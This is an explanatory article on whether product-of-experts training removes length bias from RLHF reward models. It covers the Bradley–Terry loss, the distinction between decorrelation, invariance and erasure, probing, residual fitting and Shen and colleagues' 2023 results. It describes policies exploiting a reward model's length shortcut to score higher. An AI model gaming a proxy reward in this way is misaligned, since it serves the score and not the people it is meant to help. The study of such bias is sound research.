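# Does product-of-experts debiasing remove bias from a reward model's representations?

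## What would it mean to remove a bias from a reward model?

A reward model is a language model with a scoring layer, trained on human preferences to give each response a single score. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to fit a language model to what people want. The policy is the model that developers train or select to get high scores. Because the score stands in for human judgment, the policy can exploit any mismatch between the two. In the best-known case, many reward models score long answers higher whether or not they help the reader more. Developers have several ways to correct this, and they tend to call the result "debiased", though the word can mean quite different things.

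### How preference data produces a score

The training data consist of a prompt x and two responses, of which a person preferred one (call it a) to the other (b). Nobody supplies an absolute score. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, fills the gap by turning two scores into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

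The Bradley–Terry loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability, −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)). If both responses get the same score, the loss is 0.693. It falls to 0.127 if the preferred response scores two points higher and rises to 2.127 if it scores two points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

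A term for length does not cancel in this way, because the two responses in a pair usually differ in length. Suppose people chose the longer response in 60% of pairs. A model that used only which response was longer could set the score difference at log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and lower its average loss from 0.693 to 0.673. The gain is small, but the model can get it from the first steps of training without using the meaning of the text.

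Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, describe the usual architecture. Prompt and response pass together through a backbone, which is a pretrained transformer without its word-predicting output layer. At the final token the backbone yields a vector h of d numbers, the representation. The score head, a single linear layer, maps that vector to the reward:

r(x, y) = w·h(x, y) + c

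Preference training normally changes both parts. *CRISP* (2026), a paper on reward models for cultural propriety, puts a randomly initialized head on a Qwen3 backbone and fine-tunes the two together. The loss therefore shapes h as well as the head's weights w.

The head computes one weighted sum, so two representations that differ only in directions at right angles to w receive the same reward. Since d is in the thousands for models with several billion parameters, most of what the backbone computes at that token could vary without changing the score.

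### Length as the running example

A bias feature is a property of a response that predicts the preference labels in the data but is not what the score should measure. A model takes a shortcut when it uses a bias feature to produce its output. Length is one such feature. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that annotators are instructed to pick the more informative response, and informative responses tend to be longer.

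The effect can be large. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three preference datasets and found correlations between score and length of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. They then trained policies on a score computed from length alone. On a web question-answering dataset, simulated judges preferred the resulting policy to the model it started from 56% of the time, against 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. On a dialogue dataset, the figures were 64% and 63%. These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and developers have since curated their data against verbosity, so the results may not reflect how strong the shortcut is in current models.

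Length is also awkward to call a bias, since an answer is sometimes longer because it contains more of what the reader needed. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) define a feature as spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other listed features are fixed. They concede that length may not meet this definition in practice, because it often carries information about quality that no other listed feature captures.

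Product-of-experts debiasing is one attempt to remove the shortcut during training. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) jointly trained two reward models on the same preferences: a main model with 7 billion parameters and a bias-only model with 560 million. They fed the small model noisy inputs so that it could detect little beyond coarse properties of the text, such as length. During training, they combined the two models' outputs into one prediction, hoping that the small model would capture whatever length explains and the main model would learn the rest. They then discarded the bias-only model and trained the policy on the main model's score.

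### Three claims in one word

Someone who calls the surviving main model "debiased" could be making any of three claims, which we call decorrelation, invariance and erasure.

**Decorrelation** means that the score has no correlation with the feature on some dataset. Lamparth and colleagues define a version of it, linear reliance, as the coefficient on length in a least-squares fit of the score to a set of features. They point out that this coefficient depends on the features and the dataset as well as the reward model. Subtracting the right multiple of length from the score always makes the coefficient zero on a chosen dataset, so a check on that same dataset will then pass by construction.

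Correlation also measures only linear dependence, a limitation that Li and colleagues raise against earlier debiasing methods. Suppose a reward model's score is the square of a response's length, with length measured relative to the dataset's average. Responses of length −1, 0 and 1 then score 1, 0 and 1, and the correlation between length and score is zero. If a policy writes longer responses, of length 0, 1 and 2, the scores become 0, 1 and 4, and the correlation rises to 0.96 even though the reward model hasn't changed. Lamparth and colleagues use "audit distribution" for the fixed set on which a bias is measured and "policy-induced distribution" for the responses that an optimized policy produces.

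**Invariance** means that the score does not change when only the feature changes. This is a claim about an intervention, so testing it requires matched responses. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) built such a test from grade-school math problems. For each problem, they generated a concise correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a verbose rewriting of the correct one (477 words). They then measured how often a reward model scored each correct solution above the incorrect one. Without a length bias, the two rates should match, but they differed significantly in all five reward models tested. An older model favored verbosity, while several newer ones penalized it enough to rank some short incorrect solutions above long correct ones.

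The same study shows how much decorrelation and invariance can differ. Fein and colleagues cite Skywork-Llama-8B, which then topped a leading reward-model benchmark, as a model that overcorrects against length. Yet its scores rise with length across the benchmark's varied responses, with a rank correlation of 0.27. Both can be true if the longer responses in the benchmark are also better on average. A pooled correlation mixes the reward model's treatment of length with the dataset's own link between length and quality. Matched pairs reduce the influence of that link by holding quality roughly constant, but stretching a 171-word solution to 477 words also dilutes it, which might reasonably lower its score.

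**Erasure** means that the representation carries no information about the feature, so seeing h would not help anyone guess the length. It depends only on the backbone. Erasure implies decorrelation on the same data, because the head's only input is h. Li and colleagues state this as an inequality, in which the predicted preference can never contain more information about a bias attribute than the hidden states do. The inequality does not show that decorrelation implies erasure.

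Suppose a toy reward model's representation has two coordinates, one for quality and one for length, and its head has weights w = (1, 0). The reward then doesn't depend on the length coordinate, but the representation still encodes length.

| Response | Representation h | Score w·h |
|---|---|---|
| Poor, short | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Poor, long | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Good, short | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Good, long | (1, 1) | 1 |

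If the four responses are equally common, score and length are uncorrelated. Changing length at fixed quality does not change the score. Decorrelation and invariance therefore both hold, but length can still be predicted perfectly from the second coordinate.

An unbiased score can depend on the length coordinate. Suppose we change the example so that the first coordinate equals quality plus length, while the second is still length. The head can now recover quality with w = (1, −1). A good, long response has the representation (2, 1) and scores 2 − 1 = 1, the same as a good, short one. This score is as invariant to length as before, but computing it requires subtracting the second coordinate, so deleting that coordinate would bring the bias back.

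Erasure on a dataset does not strictly guarantee invariance either. For example, a representation could be a single number that equals 1 when a response is good or long but not both, and 0 otherwise. Over the four responses in the table, this number is statistically independent of length, but it changes whenever length alone changes. Nobody would sensibly train a model to produce such a reward, but the example shows that each of the three claims needs its own evidence.

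### Measuring what a representation contains

Correlations and matched pairs require only the reward model's scores, but testing erasure requires its hidden activations. The standard tool is a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on frozen representations to predict a property of the input. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) describe the procedure for debiased text classifiers in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*. They split a model into the layers that produce the representation and the layer that classifies, ran a dataset through the first part, and paired each resulting vector with a yes-or-no label for the bias feature. They then trained the probe on those pairs while keeping the model fixed. For a reward model and length, the label could be whether a response is longer than the median.

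The probe's accuracy, the obvious result to report, can be badly misleading. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained probes on a language model's representations to predict either each word's part of speech or a tag randomly assigned to each word type, which a probe could learn only by memorizing the vocabulary. On the lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). Their probe was a neural network with two hidden layers. A linear probe has less room to memorize, but its accuracies can still bunch together near the ceiling. In their experiment, the two upper layers scored within about 0.2 percentage points of each other on parts of speech, and their order reversed when the random seed changed.

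Voita and Titov proposed measuring how much effort the prediction takes. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations but only Alice has the labels, and ask how many bits Alice must send for Bob to recover them. With n labels in K classes and no use of the representations at all, the answer is n·log₂K bits, the uniform code length. Online coding uses the representations as follows:

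1. Alice sends a first small block of labels at the uniform price.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice sends the next block using the probe's predictions. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap and confident mistakes are expensive.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until no labels remain.

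The total is the online code length. Compression, in the definition that Mendelson and Belinkov use, is the ratio of the two:

compression = uniform code length ÷ online code length

Here is an invented example with 1,000 responses, half long and half short, so the uniform code takes 1,000 bits. Representations A and B come from two reward models.

| Labels sent | Labels already seen | Cost per label, A | Cost per label, B | Total, A | Total, B |
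|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 50 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 60 | 140 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 120 | 120 |
| All | | | | 330 bits | 450 bits |

Compression is 1,000/330, or 3.0, for A and 1,000/450, or 2.2, for B. After 400 examples the two probes predict equally well, so comparing their final accuracy would probably show no difference. But length is easier to extract from A, where a probe finds it from a few hundred examples. The same measure distinguished the two tasks in Voita and Titov's experiment. The random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173, even though accuracy was higher on the random tags. The technique is still current; *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same kind of coding under its other name, prequential coding.

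A compression of 1 means that the representations saved no bits. The upper limit depends on the setup. In the example, no representation could score above 10, because the first 100 labels take 100 bits regardless of the representation. Compression values are therefore comparable only across models probed on the same data with the same blocks. The classes should also be equal in size, as Mendelson and Belinkov made them. If 80% of the responses were short, a probe that ignored h and always gave "short" a probability of 80% would use only 0.72 bits per label. The compression would then approach 1.4 even if the representation contained no information about length.

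High compression shows that length is easy to extract from h, but not that the score head extracts it. In the toy model above, a probe would learn to extract length almost at once, even though the score does not depend on length.

### Why a policy trainer should care

Mendelson and Belinkov found that a probe could often extract the bias feature more easily from text classifiers debiased with a product of experts and related methods than from ordinary ones. It is less clear whether the same holds for a reward model, and whether it does any harm there. In the standard formulation, which Lamparth and colleagues use, the ideal trained policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β), where π₀ is the policy before training and β sets how strongly training holds the policy to it. This probability depends on the reward model only through its score r, not its representation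 h. If the score did not depend on length for any response the policy might write, h could encode length without affecting the trained policy.

Under this formula, even a small leftover bias can also have a large effect. With β at 0.02, the value in one of Lamparth and colleagues' experiments, a leftover advantage of 0.1 points for a longer response multiplies its odds against a shorter one by e⁵, or about 148. The developer will have checked the score on an audit distribution, but the policy moves toward responses that the audit may barely have covered. No head could use length if the representation contained no information about it, but where length remains easy to extract, the developer relies on a single weight vector to keep canceling or avoiding it on new kinds of responses and through any later training.

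## What does product-of-experts training make the main model learn?

Shen and colleagues combined their two reward models using a rule from an older technique with a different purpose. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, wanted to model complicated data such as images of handwritten digits. He multiplies the probabilities that several models, called experts, give to a data point, then divides by the total over all possible data points so that the results sum to one. One expert can rule out a data point by giving it a near-zero probability, so the product can be much sharper than any single expert. For example, one expert might constrain the overall shape of a digit while others constrain small patches to contain pieces of stroke. Hinton's model is the whole product, so it keeps every expert after training.

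Debiasing researchers train two models as a product of experts but use only one of them afterward. Much of this work was on natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether a hypothesis sentence follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses and often made a contradiction by negating the premise, so the word "not" in a hypothesis predicts contradiction even without the premise. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first trained a bias-only model on such features and froze it. They then trained a main model in a product with it and tested the main model alone. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, proposed the same two-stage method at about the same time. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation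 by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, trained the two models together. On a fact-checking test set built so that the claim alone does not predict the label, their main model reached 66% accuracy, compared with 56% for ordinary training.

### The loss for a preference pair

Write p_b and p_m for the class probabilities from the bias-only and main models. Clark and colleagues' combined prediction is

p̂ = softmax(log p_b + log p_m)

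and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that p̂ gives to the correct class. The softmax function exponentiates its inputs and rescales them to sum to one, so adding logarithms inside it amounts to multiplying probabilities. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, add the models' logits instead, which are the raw scores before the softmax. The result is the same, because a logit and a log-probability differ only by a constant that all the classes share.

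A preference pair is a classification problem with two classes, "a preferred" and "b preferred", so the formula carries over. Let m be the main model's reward difference, r_main(x, a) − r_main(x, b), and let s be the bias-only model's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the main model gives the two classes probabilities σ(m) and σ(−m), whose log-ratio is m. Adding the two models' log-probabilities therefore gives a log-ratio of m + s:

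P̂(a preferred to b) = σ(m + s)

If a is the preferred response, the loss is −log σ(m + s). *ODIN* (2024), a paper on length bias in reward models, uses a loss of this form for two rewards computed from one shared backbone.

### Which pairs lose weight

Differentiating the loss with respect to m gives

∂loss/∂m = −(1 − σ(m + s))

The term in brackets is the probability that the product gives to the wrong answer. It sets how hard one pair pushes the main model to widen its reward difference. In ordinary training the push would be 1 − σ(m). Sanh and colleagues derive this gradient for binary classification and distinguish three cases, which look like this for a main model that has not yet learned anything:

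| Bias-only prediction | s | Push on the main model at m = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | +2 | 0.12 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0.50 |
| Confident and wrong | −2 | 0.88 |

Product-of-experts training gives less weight to pairs that the bias-only model gets right and more weight to pairs that it gets wrong. Sanh and colleagues examined the 1,000 training examples that their small model got wrong with the most confidence. In 46% of them, the model had wrongly predicted "contradiction", nearly always for a hypothesis containing a negation. The shortcut fails on these examples, and the main model learns most from them. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues note that the gradient goes to zero when the bias-only model is certain and correct, so the main model learns nothing from that example.

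Length rarely predicts the winner with that much certainty. In the earlier example, where the longer response won 60% of pairs, a fitted bias-only model gives s = ±0.41, and the pushes at m = 0 are 0.40 where the longer response won and 0.60 where it lost. The pairs it won contribute 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24 in favor of length, and the pairs it lost contribute 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.24 against it. These cancel, so at the first step the main model gets no net push to learn length. Ordinary training would give 0.30 in favor and 0.20 against.

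This balance holds only while m is zero. Once the main model has learned something else that correlates with length, the pushes no longer cancel. Describing the method as down-weighting easy examples is then no longer a good guide to the result of training.

### The main model fits a residual

Suppose that the bias-only model is frozen and that the main model is flexible enough to give any reward difference to any kind of pair. Let P be the share of pairs of one kind in which annotators preferred a. The average gradient for that kind of pair is zero when σ(m + s) = P, so the optimum is

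m* = log(P / (1 − P)) − s

The first term is the true logit, the one that best predicts what annotators chose, and the main model learns what remains after subtracting the bias-only logit. He et al. describe their method as fitting the residual of the biased classifier. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen et al., 2021) states that, at the optimum for any number of classes, the main model's probabilities are proportional to the true probabilities divided by p_b. The pairwise version above is our restatement. If the true logit is a difference between two scores, as Bradley–Terry assumes, the main model's reward equals the annotators' score minus the bias-only score, up to a constant for each prompt.

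The subtraction happens whether or not the bias-only model is right. If the bias-only model is overconfident and gives 0.82 for length where the data support 0.41, the main model learns a length penalty of 0.41 to compensate. Xiong and colleagues prove that the main model's accuracy on shifted data falls as the bias-only model's calibration error grows past a threshold. They also found that the bias-only models commonly used for language inference and fact-checking were poorly calibrated, and that rescaling those models' probabilities before training the main model improved results.

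A bias-only model that learns too much harms the main model in the same way. In a follow-up, *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) tried using a smaller but fairly capable frozen model as the bias-only model. The main model always did poorly, sometimes close to chance. They suggest this was likely because the smaller model had learned valid ways to solve the task, which the main model then avoided.

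Some researchers soften the subtraction by adding an ordinary loss on the main model alone. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adds this loss to the product loss with a weight of 0.3. The ordinary loss is smallest at the full logit, so the optimum moves between the full logit and the residual, and part of the shortcut returns. Results from Sanh and colleagues fit this. They tested on sentence pairs in which the hypothesis shares the premise's words but does not follow from it. Accuracy was 27% with ordinary training, 56% with the product loss and 41% with both. On data like the training set, the order reversed, with accuracies of 84.5%, 81.4% and 83.3% respectively.

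### When the residual does not depend on length

Clark and colleagues justify the method with an assumption about the data. They divide the input x into the bias features x_b and everything else, x_rest, and assume that the two are conditionally independent given the label c. Bayes' rule then gives

p(c | x) ∝ p(c | x_rest) · p(c | x_b) / p(c)

In a preference dataset that presents the two responses in random order, each class has a prior probability of one half, so p(c) drops out. In logits, the formula becomes a sum:

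true logit = logit from everything but length + logit from length

Subtracting a well-fitted bias-only model removes the second term exactly. The main model then learns only how the rest of the response predicts preference, and its score doesn't depend on length.

For preference pairs, the assumption is that among pairs in which the first response won, knowing which response is longer doesn't help predict which is better. Clark et al. concede that conditional independence will often be too strong an assumption, and we think it is harder to defend for preferences than for language inference. In language inference, crowd workers received a premise and a label and then wrote a hypothesis to fit. Among hypotheses written for the same label, a worker's habit of writing "not" could therefore be unrelated to the rest of the meaning. He et al. accordingly describe the legitimate features as the effect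 of the label.

In preference data, annotators label responses that have already been written. Suppose they judge quality alone. Once we know the difference in quality, the label adds no information about length, so any correlation between quality and length in the responses remains when we condition on the label. The assumption that quality and length are independent given the label therefore fails when longer answers are better on average, even if the annotators have no bias toward length.

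### A worked example

We invented the following example and did the calculations ourselves. Each pair consists of responses a and b. Let q be +1 if a is better and −1 if b is, and let l be +1 if a is longer and −1 if b is. Both q and l are +1 in half of pairs, and they are equal in 70% of pairs. Annotators care only about quality and choose a with logit 2q, so they choose the better response 88% of the time.

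A bias-only model that sees only l learns a preference for length, even though quality is responsible for the annotators' preferences. When a is longer, annotators prefer it with probability 0.7 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.119 = 0.652, whose logit is 0.63, so the bias-only model learns 0.63l and the main model learns the residual, 2q − 0.63l.

| q | l | Share of pairs | Annotators' logit | Bias-only model | Main model |
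|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 35% | 2 | 0.63 | 1.37 |
| +1 | −1 | 15% | 2 | −0.63 | 2.63 |
| −1 | +1 | 15% | −2 | 0.63 | −2.63 |
| −1 | −1 | 35% | −2 | −0.63 | −1.37 |

The annotators had no length bias, but the main model learns to penalize length. The better response in a pair gets a reward advantage of 2.63 if it is shorter and 1.37 if it is longer. A developer who looks only at the correlation between reward difference and length difference will still see an improvement, because it is about 0.09 for this model and 0.40 for an ordinary reward model that learns 2q. Training has moved the score toward decorrelation and away from invariance.

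The main model can compute this penalty only if its representation carries information about length. Among pairs with q = +1, its output depends on l, which would be impossible if the representation encoded only quality. With the previous section's toy representation, which had one coordinate for quality and one for length, the score head would be w = (2, −0.63).

Without access to length, the main model would do best by learning 1.88q, for an average loss of 0.384. With access to length, its loss falls to 0.365. That 0.019 reduction is about what an ordinary reward model gained from the length shortcut in the 60% example. Product-of-experts training therefore creates an incentive to represent length that ordinary training on the same data would not, since 2q already predicts the annotators as well as anything can.

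The incentive appears during training. At the start, the pushes for and against rewarding length cancel, as they did above. By the time the main model has learned 2q, the product predicts that the longer response wins in 71% of pairs, but it wins in only 65% of pairs in the data. Lowering the reward of long responses corrects this overestimate.

If annotators do have some taste for length and follow 2q + l, the bias-only model learns 1.09l and the main model learns about 2q − 0.09l, which is close to what a developer would want. But this depends on the numbers:

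| How often q and l agree | Annotators follow | Bias-only model learns | Main model learns | Correlation with length, ordinary model | Correlation with length, main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2q | 0.63l | 2q − 0.63l | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 70% | 2q + l | 1.09l | 2q − 0.09l | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 2q + 1.17l | 1.17l | 2q | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 2q + 2l | 1.64l | 2q + 0.36l | 0.84 | 0.54 |
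| 50% | 2q + l | 0.45l | 2q + 0.55l | 0.45 | 0.26 |

In the third row, q and l happen to be conditionally independent given the label, and the main model ends with no length term. Its score still has a 0.40 correlation with length because better responses are longer in this dataset. The first row has the lowest correlation in the table and the largest error in its treatment of length.

In the last row, length and quality are unrelated and annotators simply like long answers, but more than half of the length preference stays in the main model. The bias-only model does not take quality as an input, so its predictions average over pairs in which quality overrides length. This pulls its probabilities toward one half, so its logit is too small to subtract the full length preference, even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

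Clark and colleagues saw a main model overcorrect in their 2019 experiments. They added an artificial token to the start of each hypothesis. In 80% of examples, this token matched the correct label 90% of the time, and in the rest it was random. A second token, at the end, marked which kind of example it was, but the bias-only model was given only the first token. On test examples marked as random, the main model gave the class indicated by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give 33%. Clark and colleagues attribute this to the main model learning to subtract the bias-only model's output where that output was likely to be wrong. The main model must have used the first token to do this, because that token determined which class's probability to lower.

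Clark and colleagues reduced the problem with a learned gate that scales the bias-only logit for each example. With the gate, the average probability was 34.5%. However, the main model can learn the bias itself and set the gate to zero, and they report that this sometimes happened.

### Joint training leaves the split undetermined

So far the bias-only model has been frozen, which fixes s and therefore m*. The method of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trains both models at the same time but has much the same optimum. Their bias-only model sees only the bias features and learns from its own loss, while the combined loss updates only the main model.

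The result is different if both models learn only from the combined loss, as in Shen and colleagues' reward model. That loss depends only on the sum m + s, so adding any amount to m and subtracting it from s changes neither the combined predictions nor the loss. If annotators follow 2q + l, the main model could learn 2q and the bias-only model l. They would fit the data equally well if the main model learned 2q + l and the bias-only model learned nothing, or if the main model learned 2q − l and the bias-only model learned 2l.

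Statisticians know the problem from models that add a simple, readable component to a neural network. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *findr*, predict loan defaults with a logit that is the sum of a linear part and a neural part. They note that when both parts see the same inputs, the division between them is not identifiable without further constraints. In *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (2024), the deep network captured almost all of the linear effect when no correction was applied. Debiasing needs the larger model to leave the simple pattern to the other part.

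The split of the length effect between the two models depends on how training proceeds. Both models receive the same gradient, −(1 − σ(m + s)), so the one whose output responds faster takes the larger share. In a toy version, the bias-only model's output is a coefficient times l, the main model has one coefficient for q and one for l, and all three start at zero. Under plain gradient descent, the two length coefficients grow in proportion to the models' learning rates. If annotators follow 2q + l, these two coefficients must add up to 1. If the bias-only model's learning rate is three times the main model's, its length coefficient ends at 0.75 and the main model's at 0.25. With a ratio of 1.6, the main model's ends at 0.38. Shen and colleagues describe a ratio of three as typical, but the learning rates they list for their experiments give 1.6.

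The toy version also shows an advantage of joint training. If annotators follow 2q, the two length coefficients must add up to zero. Since they stay in a fixed positive ratio, both return to zero, and the main model learns 2q without the length penalty it would have learned with a frozen bias-only model. Large transformers trained with adaptive optimizers will not follow these proportions, so the figures can't be used to predict how a real reward model will behave. They do show that the result depends on training settings unrelated to whether length is a bias.

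Differences in capacity have a similar effect because they make some patterns easier for one model to learn than for the other. Clark and colleagues' 2020 method relies on this and also gives the smaller model a small loss of its own. They call the result a soft incentive and warn that the separation may not be clean. When they used the same architecture for both models, performance was often worse than without debiasing, and the model meant to capture only the bias frequently did as well as the main model on data like the training data.

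They therefore added a constraint meant to make the two models conditionally independent given the label. During training, they refit a small classifier on each model's features to predict the label as well as possible on its own, before multiplying the two predictions. Any information in both sets of features then counts twice, which raises the loss until one of the models drops it. On a visual question-answering test, accuracy rose from 59% without the constraint to 68% with it, compared with 58% for ordinary training. The constraint made little difference on language inference and hurt slightly on animal photographs.

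*ODIN*, a method for reward models, notes that the combined loss only splits the head's original weights into a sum of two sets. It therefore adds a second loss that directly pushes one reward's correlation with length toward 1 and the other's toward 0. *CoLD* (2025), a method for reward models that grade steps of mathematical reasoning, trains its reward model jointly with a length-bias estimator that receives noisy inputs, but it also adds an explicit length penalty.

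### The loss acts on outputs

None of these losses contains a term for what the main model's hidden layers encode. Since m = w·(h_a − h_b), where h_a and h_b are the representations of the two responses, the gradient of the product loss with respect to h_a is −(1 − σ(m + s))·w. This gradient always points along w, the score head's weights, and the bias-only model can change only its size. Length information at right angles to w has no direct effect on the loss, though updates to the backbone may still strengthen or weaken it as a side effect. Along w, keeping length information can reduce the loss, as it did in the worked example.

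The added constraints still apply to the models' outputs rather than their representations. In Clark and colleagues' 2020 method, the "features" that must be conditionally independent are in practice the models' logits. *ODIN* penalizes a score's correlation with length, but its length head extracts length from the same representation its quality head uses, so that representation has to encode length by design.

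Product-of-experts debiasing was meant to change the relation between a biased feature and the label, not to erase the feature. He et al. contrast their approach with methods that remove biased features from a representation, arguing that such features in text are mixed up with useful meaning and that removing them could hurt accuracy. Clark et al. likewise say that the features they deal with are essential to the task and cannot simply be ignored.

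## How far do the scores of such a reward model ignore length?

Product-of-experts training acts on a reward model's outputs, so any success should appear there first. There is little direct evidence, and it comes mainly from the 2023 experiments of Shen and colleagues and from one later team that retrained their method as a baseline. In both cases, the main model's score still rose with length.

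### The 2023 experiment

Shen and colleagues used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, in which people compared pairs of chatbot replies, and rm-static, a dataset derived from it. They built main models from BLOOMZ, LLaMA and Alpaca (a LLaMA model tuned to follow instructions), each with about 7 billion parameters. The bias-only model was a 560-million-parameter BLOOMZ.

Neither model received length as an explicit input. Shen and colleagues relied on the bias-only model's small size, its higher learning rate and noise in its token embeddings (the vectors that represent the words of the input) to steer it toward length. The noise obscures the meaning of each token but doesn't change the number of tokens, so the model should still be able to detect length. After training the two models jointly, they used only the main model to train policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO),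 a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The formula they print for the combined reward is

r̂(x, y) = softmax(log r_main(x, y) + log r_bias(x, y))

This formula takes the logarithm of raw rewards, which can be negative, and a negative number has no real logarithm. The formula makes sense if r_main and r_bias are exponentiated rewards. Their logarithms are then the rewards themselves, and a softmax over the two responses in a pair gives σ(m + s), the additive form from the previous section.

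The printed loss then applies a second sigmoid to the difference between the two values of r̂. If those values were probabilities, their difference could not exceed 1, so the loss could not fall below 0.31 even for perfect predictions. The most likely explanation is that the notation is loose and the loss was meant to use a single sigmoid of the sum of two rewards, but the paper does not make clear what the code computed.

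### Correlation between reward and length

Shen and colleagues measured the correlation between reward and length on the HH evaluation data. Spearman's coefficient compares how the two rank the responses, while Pearson's measures the linear relation between them.

| Main model | Spearman, ordinary | Spearman, debiased | Pearson, ordinary | Pearson, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
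| LLaMA | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Alpaca | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The correlation with length drops in all six comparisons, but most of it remains. The relative drop ranges from 8% for LLaMA to 39% for BLOOMZ, both on Spearman's measure. Shen and colleagues give no error bars, so the LLaMA change could be noise.

Other methods can bring the correlation with length much lower. Fein and colleagues took an older reward model that had not been trained against length bias and subtracted a correction based on a linear probe. On a different benchmark, the Spearman correlation between the model's scores and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07.

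A lower correlation with length is not always better, though. When better responses tend to be longer, even a score that depends only on quality correlates with length, as the previous section's worked examples showed. The remaining correlation of 0.24 for BLOOMZ could therefore mean that the model still uses length as a shortcut, that length and quality are linked in the HH data, or both. Testing matched responses that differ only in length could separate these explanations, but Shen and colleagues did not do this.

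### Response lengths after reinforcement learning

The reply lengths of policies trained on these scores are further evidence of how far the scores ignore length. For each starting model, Shen and colleagues compared the average reply length before PPO, after PPO on an ordinary reward model, and after PPO on the debiased one. The lengths appear to be in characters, since the settings capped replies at 512 tokens. The last column shows the increase in length under the debiased reward model as a share of the increase under the ordinary one.

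| Prompts | Model | Before PPO | Ordinary reward | Debiased reward | Lengthening that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | BLOOMZ | 502 | 513 | 507 | 45% |
| HH | LLaMA | 468 | 503 | 485 | 49% |
| HH | Alpaca | 513 | 689 | 586 | 41% |
| rm-static | BLOOMZ | 494 | 517 | 501 | 30% |
| rm-static | LLaMA | 473 | 513 | 489 | 40% |
| rm-static | Alpaca | 532 | 721 | 617 | 45% |

Only the Alpaca policies grew much longer. Training with the ordinary reward model added 176 characters to the average reply on HH prompts, while training with the debiased one added 73. Shen and colleagues also report that replies kept getting longer throughout training with the ordinary reward model but leveled off after a slight increase with the debiased one. These results are better evidence of a practical effect than the correlations because they come from policies trained to score well, but they don't show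 how much of the remaining growth was padding.

Judges preferred the debiased policy's shorter replies. In comparisons between the two Alpaca policies on HH prompts, counting a tie as half a win, the debiased policy won 57.5% of the time with human judges, 59.6% with GPT-4 and 61.4% with AlpacaFarm, an automated evaluation platform. Its win rates against the model from which both policies started were lower, at 54.2%, 56.4% and 59.4%. If those preferences are consistent, training with the ordinary reward model made the other policy slightly worse than the starting model, and so easier to beat.

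Shen and colleagues also say the debiased policies earn higher rewards. But for Alpaca on HH prompts, four of the five reward models they used as judges gave the debiased policy a slightly lower average reward than the ordinary one. The evidence for better replies therefore comes from the win rates, and Shen and colleagues say their human evaluation used a limited number of samples.

Lamparth and colleagues list the result as promising but "not certified" in their survey of bias corrections. They note that both test sets come from the HH data, that the paper reports no uncertainty, and that nobody measured whether the policy had learned a different bias instead.

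Shen and colleagues write that their method can reduce length bias only to some extent and "may not completely eliminate it". They present it as a way to disentangle features and feed them to separate experts, but they did not probe either model's representations. Their experiment therefore gives no direct evidence about whether the main model still encoded length.

### Did the bias-only model learn only length?

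Since a bias-only model that learns too much harms the main model, it matters whether this one captured anything besides length.

A model that always picked the longer reply would have a known accuracy. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, report that the preferred reply was longer in 58% of the pairs in their rm-static test set. A bias-only model that relied on length should therefore score somewhere near 58% on this kind of data. Shen and colleagues report the following accuracies for BLOOMZ models of different sizes:

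| Size | Bias-only model | Main model |
|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 56.4% | 57.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| 3 billion | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| 7.1 billion | 66.7% | 67.5% |

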